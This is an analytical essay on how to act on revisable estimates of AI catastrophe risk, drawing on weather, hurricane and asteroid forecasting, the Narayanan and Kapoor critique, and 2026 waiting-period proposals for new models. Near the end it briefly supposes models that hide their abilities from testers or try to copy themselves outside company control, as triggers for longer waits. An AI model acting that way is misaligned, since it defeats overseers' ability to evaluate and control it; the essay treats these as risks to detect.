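Nobody knows how much uncertainty the next five years will remove. If uncertainty shrank evenly until 2100, the next five years would remove about 7% of it. Answering one well-chosen question might remove less. In examples from the Forecasting Research Institute, the answer removes 4.7% of the uncertainty for a worried person who initially puts the risk at 25%, and 1.4% for a sceptic who initially puts it at 1%. Answering several questions would remove more, though the answers would partly overlap. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that superintelligent AI will arrive within five years and settle whether AI causes a catastrophe should expect to lose about half of their uncertainty.

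| Share of uncertainty removed | Starting at 5% | Starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% (35% chance) or 2.7% | 15% (40% chance) or 6.6% |
| 5% | 13% (28% chance) or 2.0% | 19% (34% chance) or 5.2% |
| 10% | 18% (22% chance) or 1.4% | 25% (29% chance) or 4.0% |
| 20% | 28% (15% chance) or 0.9% | 35% (22% chance) or 2.8% |
| 50% | 57% (8% chance) or 0.4% | 63% (14% chance) or 1.6% |

A share of 5% to 10% seems reasonable for a forecaster who does not expect superintelligence very soon. An estimate of 5% would then most likely fall to between 1.4% and 2%, but would have roughly a one-in-four chance of rising to between 13% and 18%. An estimate of 10% would most likely fall to 4% or 5%, but would have about a three-in-ten chance of rising to between 19% and 25%.

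These figures depend on the assumption that estimates rise and fall by equal factors. If the only important news were a rare and dramatic warning, then with the same 10% share, a 5% estimate could have a one-in-twenty chance of rising to 35% and would otherwise fall to 3.4%. Most forecasters would then see little change. The passing of time matters less. With a constant hazard rate and no other news, five years without a catastrophe lower a 5% estimate to about 4.7% and a 10% estimate to about 9.4%.

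Real forecasters will probably revise more than the table implies. If they overreact as much as the volunteers Augenblick and Rabin studied, whose estimates moved 20% too much, the factor for a 5% estimate at a 10% share grows from 3.6 to about 4.0. Correcting bad reasoning could move estimates much more, since the movement formula does not limit revisions of that kind.

### Why a tenfold fall is easier than a tenfold rise

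An estimate of 10% can rise tenfold only by reaching 100%, which means that the catastrophe has happened or become inevitable. The forecaster's own estimate implies that the chance of this is at most 10%. An estimate of 5% could rise tenfold and still be only 50%.

A tenfold fall from 10% takes the estimate to 1%, a change of only nine percentage points. A forecaster could without contradiction give this fall a 50% chance, if they gave a rise to 19% the same chance. The news would need to remove only 9% of the uncertainty, and five years of news might plausibly do this. For example, a fall of this size could be justified if researchers found a reliable way to control advanced AI.

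Equally strong evidence also changes an estimate by different factors depending on whether it points towards or away from a catastrophe. An estimate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not changes these odds to 10 to 9, or about 53%, which multiplies the estimate by 5.3. Equally strong evidence against a catastrophe changes the odds to 1 to 90, or about 1.1%, which divides the estimate by about nine.

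## How to decide on estimates that may be revised

A protective measure is worth taking when the probability of the harm is above the action threshold, which is the cost of the measure divided by the loss it would prevent. People who must decide today and cannot reconsider need only today's estimate, however much it may change later. If the decision can wait, possible revisions matter, and whether to wait depends on what new evidence is likely to arrive and how dangerous the delay is.

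### The action threshold

Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast*, explain the threshold with an outdoor event. Cancelling it costs C. Going ahead costs nothing in good weather and L in bad weather, so if the probability of bad weather is p, the expected loss from going ahead is pL. The organiser should cancel if pL is greater than C, which means

p > C / L.

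Suppose protection costs 1 unit and prevents a catastrophe that would cost 50. The threshold for buying protection is then a 2% probability of catastrophe. At an estimate of 5%, the expected loss without protection is 2.5, so buying it saves 1.5 on average.

If the choice is now or never, a possible change in the 5% estimate does not affect the decision. Suppose the estimate will become either 1% or 9% next year, with equal chance. The expected loss without protection will then be either 0.5 or 4.5, which still average 2.5. A decision-maker who ignores the 5% because it may change gives up the same 1.5 as one who ignores a 5% that will never change.

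Few real measures remove a risk entirely, so the calculation needs the difference that the measure makes:

C < (risk without the measure − risk with it) × L.

Protection that costs 1 and cuts the risk from 5% to 3% only just pays for itself. An overall p(doom) is therefore not enough to decide on a policy. Decision-makers need pairs of estimates, one with mitigations and one without, like those Saeri and colleagues collected. Amodei (2026) makes a related point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what people do.

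### When waiting pays

Now suppose the decision-maker can put off the choice for a year. If the estimate falls to 1%, below the 2% threshold, they go without protection and face an expected loss of 0.5. If it rises to 9%, they buy protection for 1. The average is 0.75, compared with 1 for buying protection today, so waiting saves 0.25.

The year's delay may itself increase the chance of catastrophe. An increase of 0.5 percentage points would add 0.005 × 50 = 0.25 to the expected loss and exactly cancel that saving, so waiting is worthwhile only if the increase is smaller.

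Jewson and colleagues give a general rule for cases where the price of protection also changes. The decision-maker should act now if

C(now) < p′ × C(later) + (1 − p′) × p̂ × L,

where p′ is the chance that the next forecast will be above the threshold, and p̂ is the chance of the bad outcome if it is not. In the example, the right side is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1% × 50 = 0.75. If protection will cost 1.5 next year instead of 1, the right side rises to 1 and waiting saves nothing, even if the delay is perfectly safe.

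Waiting for new information is worthwhile only if it could change the decision. For example, a decision-maker who will buy protection if the estimated risk is above 2% has no reason to wait if next year's estimate will be either 3% or 7%, because they would buy it in both cases.

The result can be very sensitive to how informative the news is. Suppose five years of news will either raise a 5% estimate to 18% or, more probably, lower it to 1.4%. Revisions this large are at the upper end of what seems plausible for ordinary news about AI. Waiting then saves about 0.24, enough to justify up to 0.5% of added risk. If the news is weaker and the estimate will become 13% or just under 2%, waiting saves less than 0.02, which justifies only about 0.03% of added risk. A constant hazard that totals 5% by 2100 amounts to about 0.35% over five years, so waiting would be worthwhile in the first case but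 not in the second.

Weather forecasters can work out p′ and p̂ from thousands of old forecasts. Messori, Jewson and Scher (2021), in *Decide now or wait for the next forecast*, tested the rule on real temperature forecasts and found that it led to better decisions than three simpler methods in most settings. Nobody has a comparable record of how forecasts of AI catastrophe change, so anyone who uses the rule for AI has to guess both numbers.

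### Reversible and irreversible steps

Option value is the benefit of being able to choose later, with more information. It was 0.25 in the example and arose because protection was irreversible. Once the decision-maker had paid, they could not recover the money if good news came later.

If the supplier offered a full refund, the decision-maker could buy protection now and return it if the estimate fell to 1%. This would cost 0.75 on average, the same as waiting, and would also remove the danger of the first year. Governments therefore need less certainty to adopt a measure they can easily lift, such as a short pause in training, than one they cannot undo.

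Option value can be a reason to delay a risky step as well as to delay protection, because some risky steps are irreversible too. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), it cannot take back the copies. Suppose publication would bring benefits worth 3 but carry a 5% chance of a loss of 50. Publishing today is worth 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 on average. Now suppose the company waits a year, after which the estimate is equally likely to fall to 1% or rise to 9%. If it falls, publishing will be worth 2.5, and if it rises, the company can keep the weights private and lose nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 1.25 on average, minus any benefits the public misses during the year, compared with 0.5 for publishing today.

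People can also work to create an option they do not yet have. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that society "may need the option to buy time" but lacks the technical and governance tools to do so. They asked the US government to support developing these tools, not to slow AI down immediately. Someone who thinks a slowdown will probably be unnecessary can still support this request if the tools cost little enough to develop.

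Hurricane planning is a close parallel. Regnier (2020), in *What Is Six Hours Worth*, finds that emergency managers who need less time to prepare can wait for a later and better forecast before deciding, which lowers the expected total cost of preparations and storm damage. Likewise, a government that could halt a dangerous training run within a week could wait for much clearer evidence than one that would first need two years to pass a law.

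### What hurricane forecasters know about changing forecasts

In *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, Regnier and Harr replace the single decision about whether to protect with a choice every six hours between protecting and waiting. An official should protect only if the cost of protecting, C, is less than the expected loss without protection, pL, minus the value of waiting for the next forecast.

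Two officials given the same probability may therefore be right to act differently. In Regnier and Harr's *Information Forecasting for Hurricane Preparation*, officials in Miami and Norfolk, Virginia, each face a 30% chance of hurricane-force winds in 36 hours. The Miami forecast will hardly improve for at least 12 hours, so it could make sense to order an evacuation immediately. The Norfolk forecast will improve dramatically within 6 to 12 hours, so the official there could wait and order a faster evacuation if the storm keeps coming.

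Norfolk's forecasts are also better a day ahead. Regnier and Harr simulated 10,000 storms from 53 years of hurricane tracks and set a rule for each city that would trigger preparations for 90% of the storms that hit it. With 24 hours' notice, 36% of the storms that threatened Norfolk would lead to needless preparations, compared with 48% in Miami.

Anyone who uses forecasts like these needs to know how much change is normal. Richardson, Cloke and colleagues (2024), in *Jumpiness in Ensemble Forecasts of Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Tracks*, studied forecasts that three weather centres made in 2019–21. Each centre runs dozens of slightly different simulations, called an ensemble, and averages them. When the centres updated a forecast 12 hours later, the storm's predicted position typically moved sideways by 80 to 90 km for five-day forecasts and by about 50 km for three-day forecasts. An official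 who knows this will not take a 60 km shift as a sign that something has gone wrong.

Some forecasts jump back and forth. Before Hurricane Laura struck Louisiana in August 2020, forecasts from one of three centres alternated for two days between the western and central Gulf coast, while those from the other two did not.

Richardson and colleagues found no strong link between how much a forecast jumped and how wrong it was. They advise people to judge how confident to be in a forecast by how widely the simulations differ, not by whether successive forecasts agree. Likewise, in AI surveys, disagreement among respondents is a better guide to how uncertain the figure is than a steady median.

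The study also suggests that wider ranges can make estimates steadier. One centre's simulations had agreed with each other too closely, and when the centre upgraded its system so that they spread out more, its forecasts also jumped less. If a range is too narrow, new evidence often falls outside it and forces a large revision. Experts' ranges are usually too narrow as well, so AI forecasters who consider more possibilities from the start may have less to revise later.

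Holding back part of a change to make forecasts look steady is riskier. Hurricane forecasters sometimes move the official track only part of the way towards a new result, to avoid reversing themselves if the next result swings back. Suppose an AI expert's belief rises from 5% to 9%, but the expert publishes 7% to avoid seeming erratic. A government that would act at 8% then fails to act, and the expert's next figure will probably rise even without further news. Publishing 9% with a warning that it may come down again avoids both problems.

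People also shouldn't read much into two consecutive changes in the same direction. Hewson (2017) points out in *Forecast Jumpiness*, a training course for forecasters, that in any three consecutive forecasts, at the simplest level, the second change will continue the first about half the time and reverse it the other half.

### Triggers agreed in advance

Space agencies have agreed on what to do at particular probabilities of an asteroid impact, so they do not have to argue about the right response each time the odds change. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issues warnings, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) would plan a mission to deflect an asteroid. SMPAG wrote *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) to settle which situations deserve more than routine attention. UN-SPIDER, a United Nations disaster-management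 programme, gives the two main thresholds as 1% for a warning and 10% for preparations on the ground.

Asteroid 2024 YR4 was the first to reach the warning level. Its impact odds peaked at 3.1% before falling almost to zero. IAWN issued *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) on 29 January 2025, two days after the odds passed 1%, and the UN informed all its member states, according to the Global Challenges Foundation. A week later, the network's steering committee decided what would prompt its next notice (IAWN 2025, meeting minutes).

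| Trigger | Response | What happened with 2024 YR4 |
|---|---|---|
| Odds above 1% for an object over 10 metres wide | First notice | Sent at 1.3% |
| Odds above 10% | Second notice, and planning on the ground | Odds never rose above 3.1% |
| Odds back below 1% | All-clear | Sent on 24 February 2025 |
| Odds still above 1% when the asteroid fades from view, around April 2025 | Notice with the last known figures | Not needed |

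The odds more than doubled after the first notice, but IAWN did not send another because no trigger lay between 1.3% and 3.1%. The mission planners had met in the meantime and judged it too early to begin work. An astronomer had also shown IAWN's members simulations of how the odds might change. These suggested that the odds would probably fall below 0.1%, though they might stay high until the asteroid faded from view.

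Agreeing on triggers in advance also protects against delay. At 1.3%, the warning was almost 99% likely to turn out to be unnecessary, and officials deciding on the spot could easily have waited for a few more observations. But they had already agreed that 1% was enough. The two levels also fit the threshold formula, since a notice costs very little and preparations on the ground cost a lot more.

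An estimate that hovers around a trigger could switch a response on and off repeatedly. One solution is to confirm a change before acting on it. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) reports that the odds had dropped below 1% by 21 February, but the network kept watching to confirm the drop before it sent the all-clear. Another solution is to end a measure at a lower level than the one that starts it. A government might begin a restriction when an expert panel's median reaches 10% and lift it only when the median falls below 5%. Without such a gap, a few panelists could reverse the policy by rounding their answers differently.

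Asteroid triggers work partly because three centres calculate the odds independently and get nearly the same answer. If a trigger were set at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, experts would disagree from the start about whether it had been met, because the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration put the risk far below 1% and the worried experts put it far above. AI triggers therefore have to use either the estimate of one named panel, whose members everyone has accepted beforehand, or events that both sides can observe, such as a model's escape from a test environment.

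### Whether the numbers should guide policy at all

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to using these estimates in government, but not in research or private decisions. They start from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stops companies from publishing model weights, it owes an explanation to everyone who is worse off as a result. That explanation would have to come from the forecasters, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the forecasters cannot provide one.

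Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. Past cases don't help, because nothing like AI extinction has happened. Theory works for asteroids, which obey known physics, but nobody has a reliable model of technological progress and government. Forecasters could instead point to their own record on other questions, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such a record is almost no evidence of how well someone judges rare events.

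They illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters and a large set of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so greatly exaggerates the rarest risks. Showing reliably that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with a standard scoring method.

That number is so large because only one event in a hundred in this set has a true probability below 1%. A test of only rare events would be much faster. If one forecaster gives each event a 1% chance, another gives each one in a million, and none of 230 independent events happens, the result favours the second forecaster by about ten to one. Researchers could run such a test, but skill at judging other rare events may not carry over to AI.

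Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score, a common way to grade forecasts, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that happens, so unsure forecasters have a reason to err upwards. Politicians may then misread the estimates. As chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, a figure Narayanan and Kapoor consider about a thousand times too high for that label.

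The main reply is that governments cannot avoid relying on a probability, because doing nothing relies on one too. If protection costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 50, a government that declines it is acting as if the risk were below 2%, even if it never states that figure. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, and a reader who commented on their essay asks how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk.

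Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, so they treat an unnecessary restriction as a worse mistake than failing to impose a necessary one. The threshold formula can allow for this by counting lost freedom as a cost. If lost freedom adds 4 units to the cost of a measure that otherwise costs 1, the threshold rises from 2% to 10%. People who think any restriction must first be publicly justified will reject treating lost freedom as one cost among others.

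A second reader's comment strengthens the essay's case. Judging a policy requires estimating how much it would reduce the risk, which depends on what would happen without it. With an asteroid, that is the path it would follow if nobody interfered. But a future without any AI safety work is hard to define, because AI companies already try to make their systems controllable, since customers want products that do what they ask.

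Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest when expert estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for action. If a measure is worthwhile at a 5% risk but not at 1%, experts whose estimates differ by a factor of more than 100 cannot settle whether to adopt it. The argument has less force against low-cost measures that even sceptics' estimates justify.

### Plans that do well across the range

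Robust planning means choosing measures that give acceptable results at every probability someone might reasonably hold. Adaptive planning means starting with a limited step and specifying what would lead to a larger one. The table compares invented plans for dealing with a catastrophe that would cost 50 units. Each figure is the expected total cost, including the cost of the plan, so lower is better.

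| Plan | If the risk is 0.12% | If it is 5% | If it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.06 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Modest measure now (costs 0.5, removes 40% of the risk) | 0.54 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| Severe measure now (costs 5, removes all the risk) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Prepare now for 0.3; take the severe measure on a warning (80% of catastrophes give one) | 0.57 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| The same, but only 20% of catastrophes give a warning | 0.60 | 2.6 | 8.7 |

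The last two rows assume that false alarms also occur in 5% of the cases where no catastrophe is coming.

Among the first three plans, a planner who trusts the sceptics' 0.12% should do nothing, and one who trusts the worried experts' 20% should take the severe measure. Either planner loses about 5 units if the estimate they trusted is wrong. With the modest measure, the loss is at most 1.5 units greater than with the better of the other two plans, whichever estimate is right, so a government can choose it without first deciding whom to believe.

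The adaptive plan is better still if warnings are reliable. It costs almost the same as the modest measure at 0.12% and much less at 5% and 20%. But if most catastrophes arrive without warning, it does worse than the modest measure at all three estimates. The choice between them therefore depends less on the size of the risk than on whether warnings will come in time. That is also easier for researchers to study, for example by checking whether tests would catch a model that was hiding its abilities.

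Coastal flood defence involves the same choice. A council could build a high wall now or wait for more accurate projections of sea level. Jewson and colleagues mention a third possibility, which is to build a defence now and raise it later if projected sea levels rise. They expect this to be more expensive, and the extra money pays for the option to raise the defence later.

Both approaches still require a judgement about probabilities, because someone has to choose the range. In a column for a 60% risk, the modest measure would cost 18.5 and the severe one 5, so the modest measure would no longer look safe. A planner who leaves that column out is assuming that 60% is too unlikely to consider.

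Narayanan and Kapoor also favour policies compatible with a range of estimates, but they add the stricter condition that a policy should help on balance even if the risk is negligible. The modest measure in the table would fail that condition unless it brought other benefits worth about 0.5, such as better protection against ordinary cyberattacks. The reader who questioned their confidence asks why governments should not also make sure their policies help if the risk is high.

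### Waiting periods for new AI models

Several proposals from 2026 tie action to something observable, so that people with very different estimates can agree on when to act. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Later, in November, he suggested legally requiring a company that trains a significantly more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could extend this period substantially.

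Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly short. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop rather than slow down slightly.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) both estimate how much delay the waiting periods would cause.

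| Milestone | Delay from the longer wait | Delay from a 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI research fully automated (Lifland) | About 2 months (60–90 days) | About 2 weeks |
| Nearly all white-collar work automated (Lifland) | About 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) | About 4 weeks |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 126 days (60 days) | 37 days |

These results are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used a model built by Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project. They explain that the delay is modest because researchers would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had hoped pacing might gain a year or two. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

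A short wait may still be worthwhile if it causes little loss. Suppose the wait causes a loss of 0.05 units and a catastrophe would again cause a loss of 50. The wait is then worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 20% need only believe that the wait removes 1/200 of it, while someone who puts it at 0.12% must believe that the wait removes more than four-fifths. The observable trigger lets both agree on when a wait should start, but they may still disagree about whether to have the rule.

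The wait would also give testers time to study the model, but its option value depends on what their findings could change. If a company will start using the model on day 61 whatever the tests reveal, it can use the time to prepare safeguards, but the tests cannot affect the decision. The agency could let the findings affect it by announcing asteroid-style triggers beforehand, such as doubling the wait if a model hides its abilities from testers, or extending it until the company has fixed the problem if the model tries to copy itself outside the company's control.

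Such rules need clear definitions, because companies could easily dispute whether a model has "significantly greater capabilities". Amodei also wants governments to be able to block models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this but expects disputes over judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to prevent them.

### How to report an estimate

To act sensibly on an estimate that may be revised, people need to know what it refers to and why it might change. IAWN's final notice on 2024 YR4 is a good model because it gives this information in about two pages. The last column of the table uses invented figures to show how a forecaster could do the same for AI.

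| Item | IAWN's notice | A forecast of AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 24 February 2025, with observations up to the day before | 1 December 2026 |
| Event and deadline | Collision with Earth on 22 December 2032 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, by 2100 |
| Estimate and source | 0.004%, from three centres | 4%, from one forecaster |
| Earlier figure | Peak of 3.1% | 3% a year ago; the forecaster now expects faster progress |
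| Range | Asteroid 40–90 metres wide | 80% chance that next year's figure will be between 2% and 7% |
| What could change it | Telescopes can follow the asteroid until early April 2025, and again from 2028 | 10% if progress to 2030 is rapid, 2% if it is slow |

People use the word "range" for different things, so it needs particular care. A survey's range should show how much the respondents disagree, for example by giving the middle half of their answers. One person's range around a probability is hard to interpret unless it refers to something definite, such as where that person expects their own estimate to be in a year. Readers can check that kind of range later, even if the catastrophe never happens.

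The conditional figures in the last row must also be consistent with the headline estimate, and they are if the forecaster gives rapid progress a one-in-four chance. Readers with a different view of AI progress can use the published figures to work out their own estimate.

When an estimate changes, the forecaster should say whether the cause was new evidence, a correction to earlier reasoning, a change in the danger or a change in the question. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want every forecast to come with an explanation of the process and evidence behind it, and they want policymakers to ignore surveys that only combine researchers' answers. A forecaster who takes a safeguard into account should also give the estimate without it. If the risk falls from 10% to 4% because governments have imposed a safeguard, an official who sees only the 4% might conclude that the safeguard is no longer necessary.
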